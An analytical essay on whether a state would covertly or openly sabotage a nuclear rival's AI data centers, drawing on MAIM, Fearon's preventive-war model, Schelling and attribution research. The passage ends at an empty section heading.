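# Would sabotage of a nuclear power's AI infrastructure escalate to war?

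## The claim that attacking AI data centers would start a war

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers, chips, power and cooling plants, networks and stored models that developers need to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. A data center is a building or campus full of specialised computers. Training is the long computation that turns data into a model, and the finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons.

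Strategists disagree about whether a state that feared a rival's AI would sabotage the infrastructure behind it. Some expect that it would, and a few want to build a system of deterrence on that expectation. Others answer that nobody would attack American or Chinese data centers, because the attack could start a major war. They may well be right about a missile strike, but they are much less obviously right about damage that the victim never notices.

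### Why a rival might want to disable AI infrastructure

The fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Wildeford and Delaney summarize the usual reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The first state to build superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, improve its cyber offense and defense and its battlefield strategy, and speed up its weapons research. Together these gains might put it so far ahead that even a nuclear-armed opponent could not resist. A state in a hurry might also lose control of its AI, which would harm other countries as well as its own.

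Either fear can be dangerous even if it is wrong, because leaders act on what they believe. Wildeford and Delaney themselves doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, since progress may come without a sudden jump, a rival could steal the model, and nuclear forces might stay usable. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly cautions that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most tasks) does not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth and power. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the mere perception of a severe enough threat may tempt a state into a preventive attack, one that aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later.

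Data centers are also exposed. In a June 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that a country can spread its nuclear weapons over submarines, planes and bunkers, whereas a data center stays in one place and is visible to satellites. Damage could also come through the supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), based on twelve months of interviews with more than 100 specialists, concludes that American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, that most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

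### The ladder from espionage to open hostilities

The best-known account of how such an attack might unfold is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They describe five rungs:

1. Espionage. Intelligence services find out what a rival's AI project can do and where it is weak. Nothing breaks.
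2. Covert sabotage. The attacker does damage in such a way that the victim does not notice it, or cannot show who did it. An insider or a hacker might, for instance, quietly degrade training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker uses software to disrupt the power or cooling of a data center, and the victim can see that someone has attacked it.
4. Kinetic attack. The attacker uses physical force, such as a missile, a drone or a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this step would probably be unnecessary.
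5. Broader hostilities. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Moving up this ladder is escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. So an attacker may think it has stayed on the same rung when the victim sees an escalation.

The threshold is the point on the ladder at which a victim is expected to respond with armed force. It could naturally fall in three places. The first is between covert sabotage and overt cyberattack, where the victim can first see what has happened and press its leaders to respond. The second is between overt cyberattack and kinetic attack, where physical force begins. The third is between kinetic attack and broader hostilities, where the fighting is no longer about AI. If an attacker expects the threshold to be at the second place but the victim has set it at the first, the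 attacker could start a war with a cyberattack it considered safe.

The rungs are ordered by how visible and violent they are, not by how much damage they do. Covert sabotage that spoils a year of training could set a project back further than bombing a building that the owner can replace.

Like *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible future, perhaps the default one, shaped by the "threat of sabotage". Sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. The prospect of it could make countries police themselves, even if no sabotage occurs. The paper expresses considerable doubt about how likely or stable such a regime would be.

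### The Manhattan Project proposal and the objection to it

The ladder is part of an argument against a U.S. government program to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a program in 2024. The commission called it a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the project that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

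Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had sketched a project of this kind a few months earlier in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the government to take charge, the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Harris and Harris later worked out what security such a project would need, including a new data center with protection designed in from the start, cleaner supply chains and much stricter control of staff.

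Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that the proposal for a U.S. crash program to build superintelligence assumes rivals would consent to it. China would see such a program as a U.S. bid for dominance and would have every reason to sabotage it before it succeeded. They call the resulting situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals meet any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument into numbered claims, beginning with the claims that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and that, if China expects this, it will resort to sabotage.

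Deterrence can discourage an attack or a bid for dominance by threatening retaliation (punishment) or by making the attempt unlikely to succeed (denial). MAIM rests largely on denial, since a government has little reason to pay for a crash program that it expects others to sabotage. But it also involves some punishment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that, to be deterred, the racing state must believe there is a substantial risk of either sabotage or military escalation.

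### The reply

The reply to the objection accepts that China would hate to lose the race. It denies that China would do anything violent about it. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An attack on a nuclear power's data centers carries a serious risk of major war.
2. Rival governments know this.
3. They would rather fall behind in AI than fight such a war.
4. So they will not attack.

The reply rejects the claim, in IAPS's formulation, that China will turn to sabotage if it expects disempowerment. The threat of sabotage is supposed to stop the bid for dominance, but on this view the threat of war would stop the sabotage.

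No prominent advocate of American AI dominance seems to have made this whole argument in his own words. Aschenbrenner comes closest. In the interview with Patel, he said that the United States would end up protecting its data centers with "the threat of nuclear retaliation", and compared this with West Berlin, which Eisenhower and Kennedy defended by threatening nuclear war. That would support premise 1, but he did not draw the conclusion. He called the arrangement a terrible option, said that China would have an "enormous incentive for first strike" if it was about to lose, and added that the Chinese might simply blow up the data center.

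According to *Securing Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the two ask what it would take to protect a national AI project's infrastructure and secrets from hostile states. They leave aside whether such a project is wise. The security they call for would work as deterrence by denial, since it makes sabotage harder.

The clearest support for the later premises comes from people who do not advocate dominance. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also describe a strategy built on the reply, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard for outsiders to judge. They call this strategy risky and do not recommend it, but they say it is not obviously riskier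 than MAIM without agreed limits. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose the race, find it "hard to imagine" that either superpower would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until a late stage.

They do not think this is guaranteed. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Patell and Guest likewise allow that a government might consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking to escape a threat to its survival. They report that opinions on preventive conflict vary very widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial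 Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of variables that raise or lower the risk of preventive war.

### A gap in the third premise

The reply has a problem even before secrecy is considered. Premise 3 compares falling behind with fighting a major war, and nearly everyone would agree that the war is worse. But a government considering an attack has to choose between probably falling behind and launching an attack that might or might not start a war.

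A simple model makes the difference plain. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the rival's project, *h* the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination, and *D* the harm of being dominated. Let *p* be the chance of major war that the attack adds, and *W* the harm of that war. If a government weighs only these things, attacking looks worthwhile when

*s* × *h* × *D* > *p* × *W*.

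Suppose, for illustration, that leaders think domination is half as bad as war, put the chance of domination at 40%, and give sabotage a 50% chance of working. These leaders agree with premise 3, but they would still attack if they believed that doing so added less than a 10% chance of war (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1).

The reply therefore needs the stronger premise that rivals would rather risk falling behind than risk the war a given attack might start. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two risks in roughly this way. Whether the premise holds depends on the size of *p*, which varies between rungs of the ladder.

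### Open attacks and hidden ones

The claim is most persuasive for a kinetic attack. The victim and its public would know about the attack at once, and the attacker would often be easy to identify. A government that did not respond to a missile strike on its own territory would have to explain why. The claim is less clear for an overt cyberattack, although Wildeford and Delaney think that one could also risk nuclear war, because American doctrine in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

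If the sabotage is covert, however, the victim may mistake a spoiled training run for an engineering failure and see no reason to retaliate. Or it may suspect sabotage but be unable to show who did it, and then it has to decide whether to risk a war on a guess. In both cases *p* falls, at least while the secret holds, and premise 1 is much weaker. Aschenbrenner granted this in the same interview when he said that China could attack a data center without attribution (the process of deciding, and sometimes announcing, who was responsible). Harris and Harris report that national security professionals consider it a real possibility that China will copy the work of an American laboratory that is close to superintelligence, then sabotage the laboratory in "an obfuscated or deniable way" while Chinese companies finish the work.

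Further evidence comes from what people who want America to win propose to do to China. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to prepare "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project", after the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Harris and Harris want the project they propose to include, from the start, operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. CNAS recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. China is also a nuclear power, so anyone who recommends covertly sabotaging its AI must think the danger of war is tolerable. It is difficult to see why Chinese planners would judge sabotage of American AI differently. These proposals are evidence only of what strategists expect, and the strategists could be wrong.

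Sabotage that nobody notices may delay a project, but it warns no one, so it does little for a deterrence regime that depends on rivals' fear of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues also consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI program. They warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and so overrate its chances in a war.

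Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a deterrence regime and an unrestrained AI race both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which is worse. A government that trusts too much in the claim that attacking data centers would start a war might race ahead, believing nobody will attack its own.

The reply leaves several questions about hidden attacks open. Would a nuclear power go to war over limited damage to a data center, even if it knew who was responsible? How long can sabotage stay hidden, and what do leaders do when they strongly suspect someone but have no proof they can publish? Would they treat sabotage discovered months later as an act of war, or as something closer to espionage? Can an attack be quiet enough to avoid retaliation and still do enough damage to stop a project on which a government has staked its future?

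## What deterrence theory predicts about limited attacks

The inequality *s* × *h* × *D* > *p* × *W*, which tests whether sabotage looks worthwhile to a government, treats success as all or nothing and counts no cost except war. A more realistic version lets the attack avert only part of the loss and adds a term for other costs. The government attacks if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *e* × *W* + *c*.

Here *q* is the probability the government assigns to the rival gaining decisive power, *L* is the loss this would bring, and *s* is now the share of that loss that the attack averts. *e* is the probability of major war that the attack adds, *W* is the loss from that war, and *c* covers any other losses, such as those from sanctions or losing intelligence sources.

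Suppose, purely for illustration, that *L* is 60, *W* is 100, *s* is 0.3 and *c* is zero. If leaders put *q* at 0.2, the attack averts an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 3.6, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 3.6% chance of war. If they put *q* at 0.8, the limit rises to 14.4%. Setting *c* at 2 lowers these limits to 1.6% and 12.4%. Sanctions would therefore restrain a mildly worried government much more than a frightened one.

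Only the added risk of war counts towards *e*, so leaders who expect a war anyway once their rival has pulled ahead may think an early attack adds little risk. The value of *s* depends on how quickly the rival can recover, which is hard to know in advance.

Since *q* is a belief, a government's own claims can also persuade its rivals to attack. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, therefore advises the country that leads the race not to oversell AI as a military game-changer. He adds that China may not want to attack. Its leaders might let the Americans develop the technology first, copy the results and try to put them to use faster, and sabotage would then set back the work they hoped to steal.

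Some theorists think that in an AI race, the damage a disaster would do does not affect a state's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state with probability π of disarming its enemy strikes only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is any other loss from striking. A larger *D* raises this threshold. In the paper's model of the AI race, a state decides whether to deploy an unsafe system before its rival does. Waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely, so *D* does not affect the decision. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that mutually assured destruction is "no longer a deterrent".

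That may be true of the decision to deploy, but a state that attacks a data center adds a risk of war that it could have avoided by waiting. The attacker therefore has to keep *e* × *W* in the inequality.

### Why a state might prefer a fight now to peace later

The standard theory of preventive war comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He tries to explain why states fight when war is destructive and some bargain would nearly always leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rising state ever to attack it.

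Fearon makes this exact. Suppose that the rising state would win a war today with probability *p₁* and from next year on with the higher probability *p₂*. The declining state pays a cost *C* if it fights, and it multiplies the value of each successive year by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Even if the rising state concedes everything today, the declining state does better to attack when

δ*p₂* − *p₁* > *C*(1 − δ)².

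In another example, controlling everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, so with δ at 0.9, controlling it forever is worth 10. The other values are *p₁* = 0.5, *p₂* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5. Fighting now gives the declining state half of 10, less 0.5, or 4.5. Peace gives it at most 1 this year and a twentieth of the stakes each year after that, because the rising state will demand the rest. The total is at most 1.45, so the declining state fights.

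If *C* is raised to 40 to represent nuclear war, fighting is worth −35, and the declining state prefers peace even if it loses everything from next year on. The harm from a destructive enough war therefore outweighs the preventive motive. But this model allows only war or peace. Sabotage is a third option, with an expected loss of *e* × *W* + *c* instead of *C*, and a state deterred from starting a nuclear war might still choose it.

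In 1914, fear of Russia's growing military power made German leaders more willing to risk war. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon notes that the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not think Germany's preventive motive caused the First World War by itself, because Berlin seems to have hoped that Russia would back down. A limited attack on a nuclear power would also require a willingness to risk war.

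Powell (2006) later argued that preventive war and other commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Many people expect superintelligence to cause such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the theory to AI. It estimates a more than 50% chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, in which case nobody could punish that country for breaking its earlier treaties. The essay also describes a problem of private information, Fearon's other explanation for war, because satellites can show how large a data center is but not which algorithms run inside.

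Patell and Guest agree that credible promises are hard to make here. Incentives that bind a government today may look trivial after AI has made it far stronger, and its intentions may change as its power grows. But they think the problem eases once the rival has realistic doubts. It may be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If leaders give each of these an even chance, independently of the others, they put the danger at one in eight, and with the earlier numbers the ceiling on *e* falls to 2.25%. Such a government might accept a reassurance that would never convince one certain of the danger.

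Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power in this way. In his chapter in the Kreps and colleagues volume, he argues that AGI will probably not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that, a state would need either a first strike that disarms its opponent or a nearly perfect defense. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defense would have to stop decoys, maneuvering missiles and bombs smuggled in with other contraband. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with the United States but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. If a state that loses the AI race can still deter invasion, *L* is much smaller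 than talk of domination suggests, and states have less reason to attack preventively.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) leaves open whether nuclear deterrence will survive AGI and considers both cases. If it survives, a country that loses the AGI race can no longer police distant regions but can still protect its own territory. If AGI can disable nuclear arsenals, governments will take dangerous steps to save them, such as giving more people the authority to launch or building systems that launch automatically. Sabotaging a rival's AI would be another such step, and a government that expected to lose its deterrent would have the strongest reason to act while the deterrent still worked.

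The case for attacking depends heavily on the belief that AI will make nuclear weapons useless. Fearon's arguments against this from physics and logistics seem strong to me, but a frightened government might not find them reassuring enough to risk its survival on.

### Nuclear war over servers

The victim would almost certainly not risk nuclear war deliberately over destroyed servers, because the servers are already gone and a nuclear strike would invite another in return. Ellsberg (1968) observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would also harm whoever made them. But a threat only has to be plausible enough to deter. In the illustration above, a 4% chance of war is enough to deter leaders who put *q* at 0.2 but far too little to deter those who put it at 0.8.

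In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), Thomas Schelling explained how a threat that nobody would choose to carry out can still have some force. A government can take steps that might lead to nuclear war through accident, misjudgment or loss of control, without threatening to start one on purpose. The usual illustration is two people chained together at the edge of a cliff, with a prize for whoever holds out longer. In a retelling on the History News Network, one of them dances closer and closer to the edge. His threat to risk a fall is credible even though a threat to jump would not be.

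For an attack on a data center, *e* is therefore the product of the probabilities of each step toward war. If there is a 40% chance that the victim responds with limited military force, and a 10% chance that the fighting then escalates to major war, the attack adds a 4% chance of a major war that neither side wanted.

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which the states bid by taking risks. The side with the weaker army can win if it cares more about the outcome and is willing to run a higher risk. This favors an attacker that believes its survival is at stake over a victim that has lost only expensive hardware. But a victim that also believes AI will decide the balance of power would see the loss as much greater, and its leaders would be likelier to respond and slower to back down. If each chance in the chain doubles, to 80%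 and 20%, *e* becomes 16%, which is above the 14.4% ceiling. Belief in the importance of AI thus strengthens both the attacker's reason to attack and the victim's reason to fight back, and we cannot tell from theory which effect is larger.

An attacker can try to keep *e* low by moving in small steps. Schelling discusses these salami tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he imagines a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits down and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no step is much worse than what his parents have already let pass. A saboteur could likewise start with a brief disruption and make each later one slightly longer. The victim would probably find that no single disruption was worth a war.

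Glenn Snyder described the wider pattern, known as the stability-instability paradox, in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965). If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer starting smaller conflicts. But Snyder also saw that the chance of a small conflict gradually escalating may discourage them from starting one.

Robert Jervis, who restated the paradox in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), accepted its logic but doubted how much it applies in practice. The paradox would make small conflicts safe only if leaders were confident they could keep them small. Since wars can escalate when nobody wants them to, mutual vulnerability should make leaders cautious about serious provocations too. Snyder's argument therefore applies best to attacks that create few opportunities for unintended escalation, such as a brief cyber disruption,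 while Jervis's applies best to those that create many, such as a missile strike on the American or Chinese mainland.

Goldstein and Salib describe something close to the paradox without naming it. They argue that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike for invading Ukraine because the stakes for Americans were too low, and that nuclear powers generally keep nuclear threats out of proxy wars. They expect nuclear weapons to keep deterring an invasion of American territory. An attack that damaged a data center in Texas would fall between these cases, since it would hit American soil but take no territory and might kill nobody.

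### When a data center also serves the military

Inadvertent escalation happens when an attacker does something on purpose without realizing that the victim will see it as a serious step up. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how this could happen when command, warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. An enemy might attack such a satellite only to win a conventional battle, and Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

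Acton describes three ways a limited attack can lead to nuclear use. The victim may misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. It may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and feel pressure to use its weapons early. Or it may fear losing systems that would limit the damage in a nuclear war, such as missile defense, and act before they are gone. In each case the danger depends on how the victim uses the system that was attacked, which the attacker may not know.

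A building that only trains commercial AI models carries little danger of this kind. But cloud companies rent the same computers to many customers, including armed forces. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. An attacker that thought it was disrupting a company's training run might also interrupt military planning or logistics, and an attack on the local power supply could reach a nearby base. The victim might then respond to an attack on its armed forces that the attacker never intended.

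The risk of mistaking sabotage for the start of a war is highest in a crisis. Fearon points out that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy penetrated it or it simply broke down. He thinks this could make leaders slightly less eager to start complex operations, since they cannot trust their own equipment. That is plausible in peacetime. But during a standoff over Taiwan, officials could take a sudden loss of computing power for the start of a war, even if they would have dismissed it a month earlier.

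So the legal status of a target is a poor guide to *e*, which depends on what else relies on the target. The victim knows more about this than the attacker does. A government that wanted to avoid accidents could keep its nuclear and military systems well apart from AI training and tell its rivals it had done so. But its rivals would then also know which attacks were less likely to start a war.

### Deterring attacks below the threshold

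Deterrence by punishment works badly against a sub-threshold attack, one meant to avoid an armed response. No one would believe a threat to destroy a city over a spoiled training run. Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, considers it certain that some attacks are too subtle, limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response. Neither the attacker nor the victim can be sure in advance which attacks these are.

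The victim could instead threaten a smaller punishment, such as sabotaging the attacker's own AI. But a state that is losing the race might gladly accept the exchange, which Mueller compares to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. To deter such a state, the victim has to threaten something that hurts more than the loss of a weaker AI program, and the attacker may doubt that the victim would carry out that threat. Drawing a precise line does not solve this either, because the attacker then knows how far it can go. And if the attacker expects to remain hidden, the threat of punishment may hardly deter it, although small and subtle attacks tend to achieve less.

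Choosing where to build data centers involves this trade-off. Mueller mentions that a state can make escalation look more likely by placing vulnerable assets near civilians, much as troops in an exposed position can serve as a tripwire. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead recommends remote data centers, following the superpowers' practice of building missile silos far from large cities. Building near civilians raises *e* and so discourages attacks, but more people would die if deterrence failed. Building remotely makes an attack less dangerous for everyone and therefore more tempting. People have a reason to prefer remote sites if they want sabotage to work as a check on superintelligence, but not if they want to prevent all sabotage.

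Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think threats are the wrong tool in cyberspace. In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they argue that networks keep rivals in constant contact, so a strategy that measures success by the absence of attacks will always seem to fail. They instead propose persistent engagement, in which a state operates continuously against its opponents, finds and closes weaknesses before others exploit them, and keeps adversaries busy. In later work they describe an "agreed competition", in which states tacitly accept much hostile cyber activity as long as it stays short of armed conflict.

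This would support the view that covert cyber sabotage can stay below the threshold. But the theory mainly concerns states that gain advantages bit by bit, through espionage, theft and modest disruption. It is less clear that such tacit rules would cover an operation meant to destroy a project on which a government has staked its future. A small success would stay within the familiar competition but probably not change the race, while the rules may no longer apply to a complete success.

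Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) gives a wider list of means: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Nye uses "entanglement" to mean interdependence, not the mixing of military systems that worries Acton. A collapse of the leading American AI companies would probably shake financial markets on which Chinese exporters also depend, which raises *c*. This effect should weaken if the two economies continue to separate.

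Norms could also raise *c* by making sabotage embarrassing or diplomatically damaging. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that as officials come to see superintelligence as a threat to national survival, disrupting its development will become easier to justify at home and abroad. If they are right, the norm against sabotage would weaken as leaders became more tempted to break it.

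That leaves denial, which lowers *s*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient however the technology develops. Spare capacity and separate sites do not directly threaten anyone, and they work even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. But they cost money, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

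Denial also deters less when the attacker expects to lose little by trying. Suppose that better protection cuts *s* in the inequality from 0.3 to 0.01. With *q* at 0.8, the attack still averts an expected loss of 0.48. That is too little to justify even a 1% chance of major war, but more than enough if the attacker thinks the operation is nearly free and will never lead to war. Mueller likewise argues that a low chance of success deters people only if they lose something by trying. A hacker may lose very little, so defenses that would discourage a missile strike might merely lead the hacker to try more often.

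### Is the threat of sabotage itself credible?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of sabotage behind MAIM can be deterred, for instance by the possibility of a nuclear response, which the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open. If China's leaders fear the response to an attack, Washington may treat their threat as a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney also see a salami-slicing problem, because AI improves a little at a time, unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, and no single improvement may seem worth a confrontation.

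Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, with a rival disabling a threatening project before it succeeds. No state has to absorb a first strike and then carry out a suicidal promise to retaliate. They add that the rival doesn't have to be identifiable, because a developer will fear sabotage whether or not it can tell who did it.

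This answers part of the objection well. Retaliation after a nuclear attack is hard to make credible because it comes too late to save anyone. Sabotage before a rival reaches superintelligence could still prevent the loss, so a government might carry it out from simple self-interest. But sabotage serves that interest only if *q* × *s* × *L* exceeds *e* × *W* + *c*. Calling the attack preemption does not reduce *e*, which was Wildeford and Delaney's concern.

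Mueller follows the stricter usage, in which an attack is preemptive only if it forestalls a blow that the enemy is about to strike; otherwise it is preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. The government running the project would surely describe the sabotage differently, and the risk of escalation depends on how that government sees it.

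In their reply on red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja propose one fairly definite line, a large fleet of AIs doing AI research fully autonomously, but they also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. No one knows exactly where that limit lies, yet no one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

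The power grid example gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's point that ambiguity can deter, but rivals may have had little reason to attack the grid in peacetime anyway. The example also supports Wildeford and Delaney, which counts against MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the grid, a similar threat might protect the data centers that the grid supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja would need to explain why ambiguity works for the government threatening sabotage but not for the government threatening to retaliate.

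The two threats also differ in who has to act first. *Credible Commitments* distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which means making someone do something or stop doing it. A state making a deterrent threat can set a tripwire and wait indefinitely for its opponent to move. A state that wants its rival to halt an AI project already under way has to set a deadline and act if the rival misses it. The developer only has to continue as before, so the saboteur must be the first to raise the risk of war.

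*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique, also objects on practical grounds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. These objections count strongly against a campaign of physical strikes but apply less to quieter interference with a few important training runs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether a state could repeat such sabotage and whether it would lead to further escalation.

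Even a credible threat might fail to stop a determined developer. The RAND critics pointed out that a government that gives in loses its AI program, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage doesn't succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the developer would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less alarming methods of research, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning. This reply has some merit, but a government that expects to gain lasting dominance has a strong reason to accept the expense, and MAIM most needs to deter that kind of government.

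## What secrecy and attribution change

In the attacker's calculation, secrecy lowers two of the terms that weigh against attacking, *e* (the probability of major war that the attack adds) and *c* (sanctions and other losses). Both stay close to zero while the victim does not know it was attacked. They rise when the victim works out who was responsible, and again when its public finds out.

### How a government decides who did it

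Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, though people often treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Governments choose how much effort to spend on it and "when attribution is good enough for action". In simplified form the process has four stages, but investigators often move back and forth between them.

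1. Technical traces. Investigators examine how the intruders got in, what code they ran and which servers they used. Many groups reuse servers and software, so investigators can link one intrusion to another. Working hours and language settings also give hints, but a careful attacker can fake both.
2. Other intelligence. Computer code rarely reveals a motive, so agencies add intercepted calls, human sources and knowledge of the politics. After a large spying campaign against the Pentagon, NASA and others came to light in 1998, American investigators even checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. With the help of such sources they traced the campaign, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.
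3. A judgment of confidence. Analysts compare rival explanations and say how probable they find each one. They can often establish how an intruder got in, but who gave the order, and why, is much harder to know.
4. A political decision whether to announce the result. Publishing evidence makes an accusation more credible and helps others defend themselves, but it can expose intelligence sources. In October 2012 the U.S. defense secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly connecting the two. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for hacking American organizations.

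The victim of covert AI sabotage may never investigate it. Rid and Buchanan note that organizations often decide how hard to investigate by how much damage they can see. A company whose training run produces a disappointing model may change some settings and try again. If it does investigate, it needs time and rare skills, and in a crisis political leaders may act before the analysts reach a conclusion.

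Rid and Buchanan are nonetheless fairly optimistic about attribution. They think attackers cannot count on causing serious harm anonymously, since even skilled intruders make mistakes. But almost all their evidence comes from reports that security companies published, so it covers intrusions that somebody noticed and investigated, and we can't tell from it how many others stayed hidden.

### What the victim knows and what it admits

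An attack that nobody notices creates no immediate pressure to retaliate, but the pressure may come later if an audit or a defector reveals the sabotage. By then the victim may have repaired the damage and have little reason to fight over it, or it may have fallen behind and be angrier than if it had found out right away.

If the victim notices the attack but can't attribute it, its leaders have to answer for the damage without knowing whom to punish. They can tighten security and watch the most likely suspects more closely. Retaliating against the wrong country would start a new conflict and leave the real attacker unpunished. Strong suspicion may still push leaders into what they see as precautions, such as putting forces on alert, which the suspect may find threatening.

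Leaders who know who carried out the sabotage, but have not told the public, have the most freedom. They can complain privately, retaliate in secret or do nothing. Once they name the attacker, their opponents at home can ask why they have not responded. The American response to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign inside U.S. infrastructure, suggests that even then they do not have to use force.

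When a government does not name an attacker, outsiders often cannot tell whether it doesn't know who was responsible or has chosen not to say. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), attackers with suspected links to China used AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) against Taiwan's government networks in July 2026 and took more than 2,500 personnel files. Taipei confirmed the intrusion in mid-August but did not name a culprit. It may have lacked proof, or had proof but seen no advantage in a public quarrel with Beijing.

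### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

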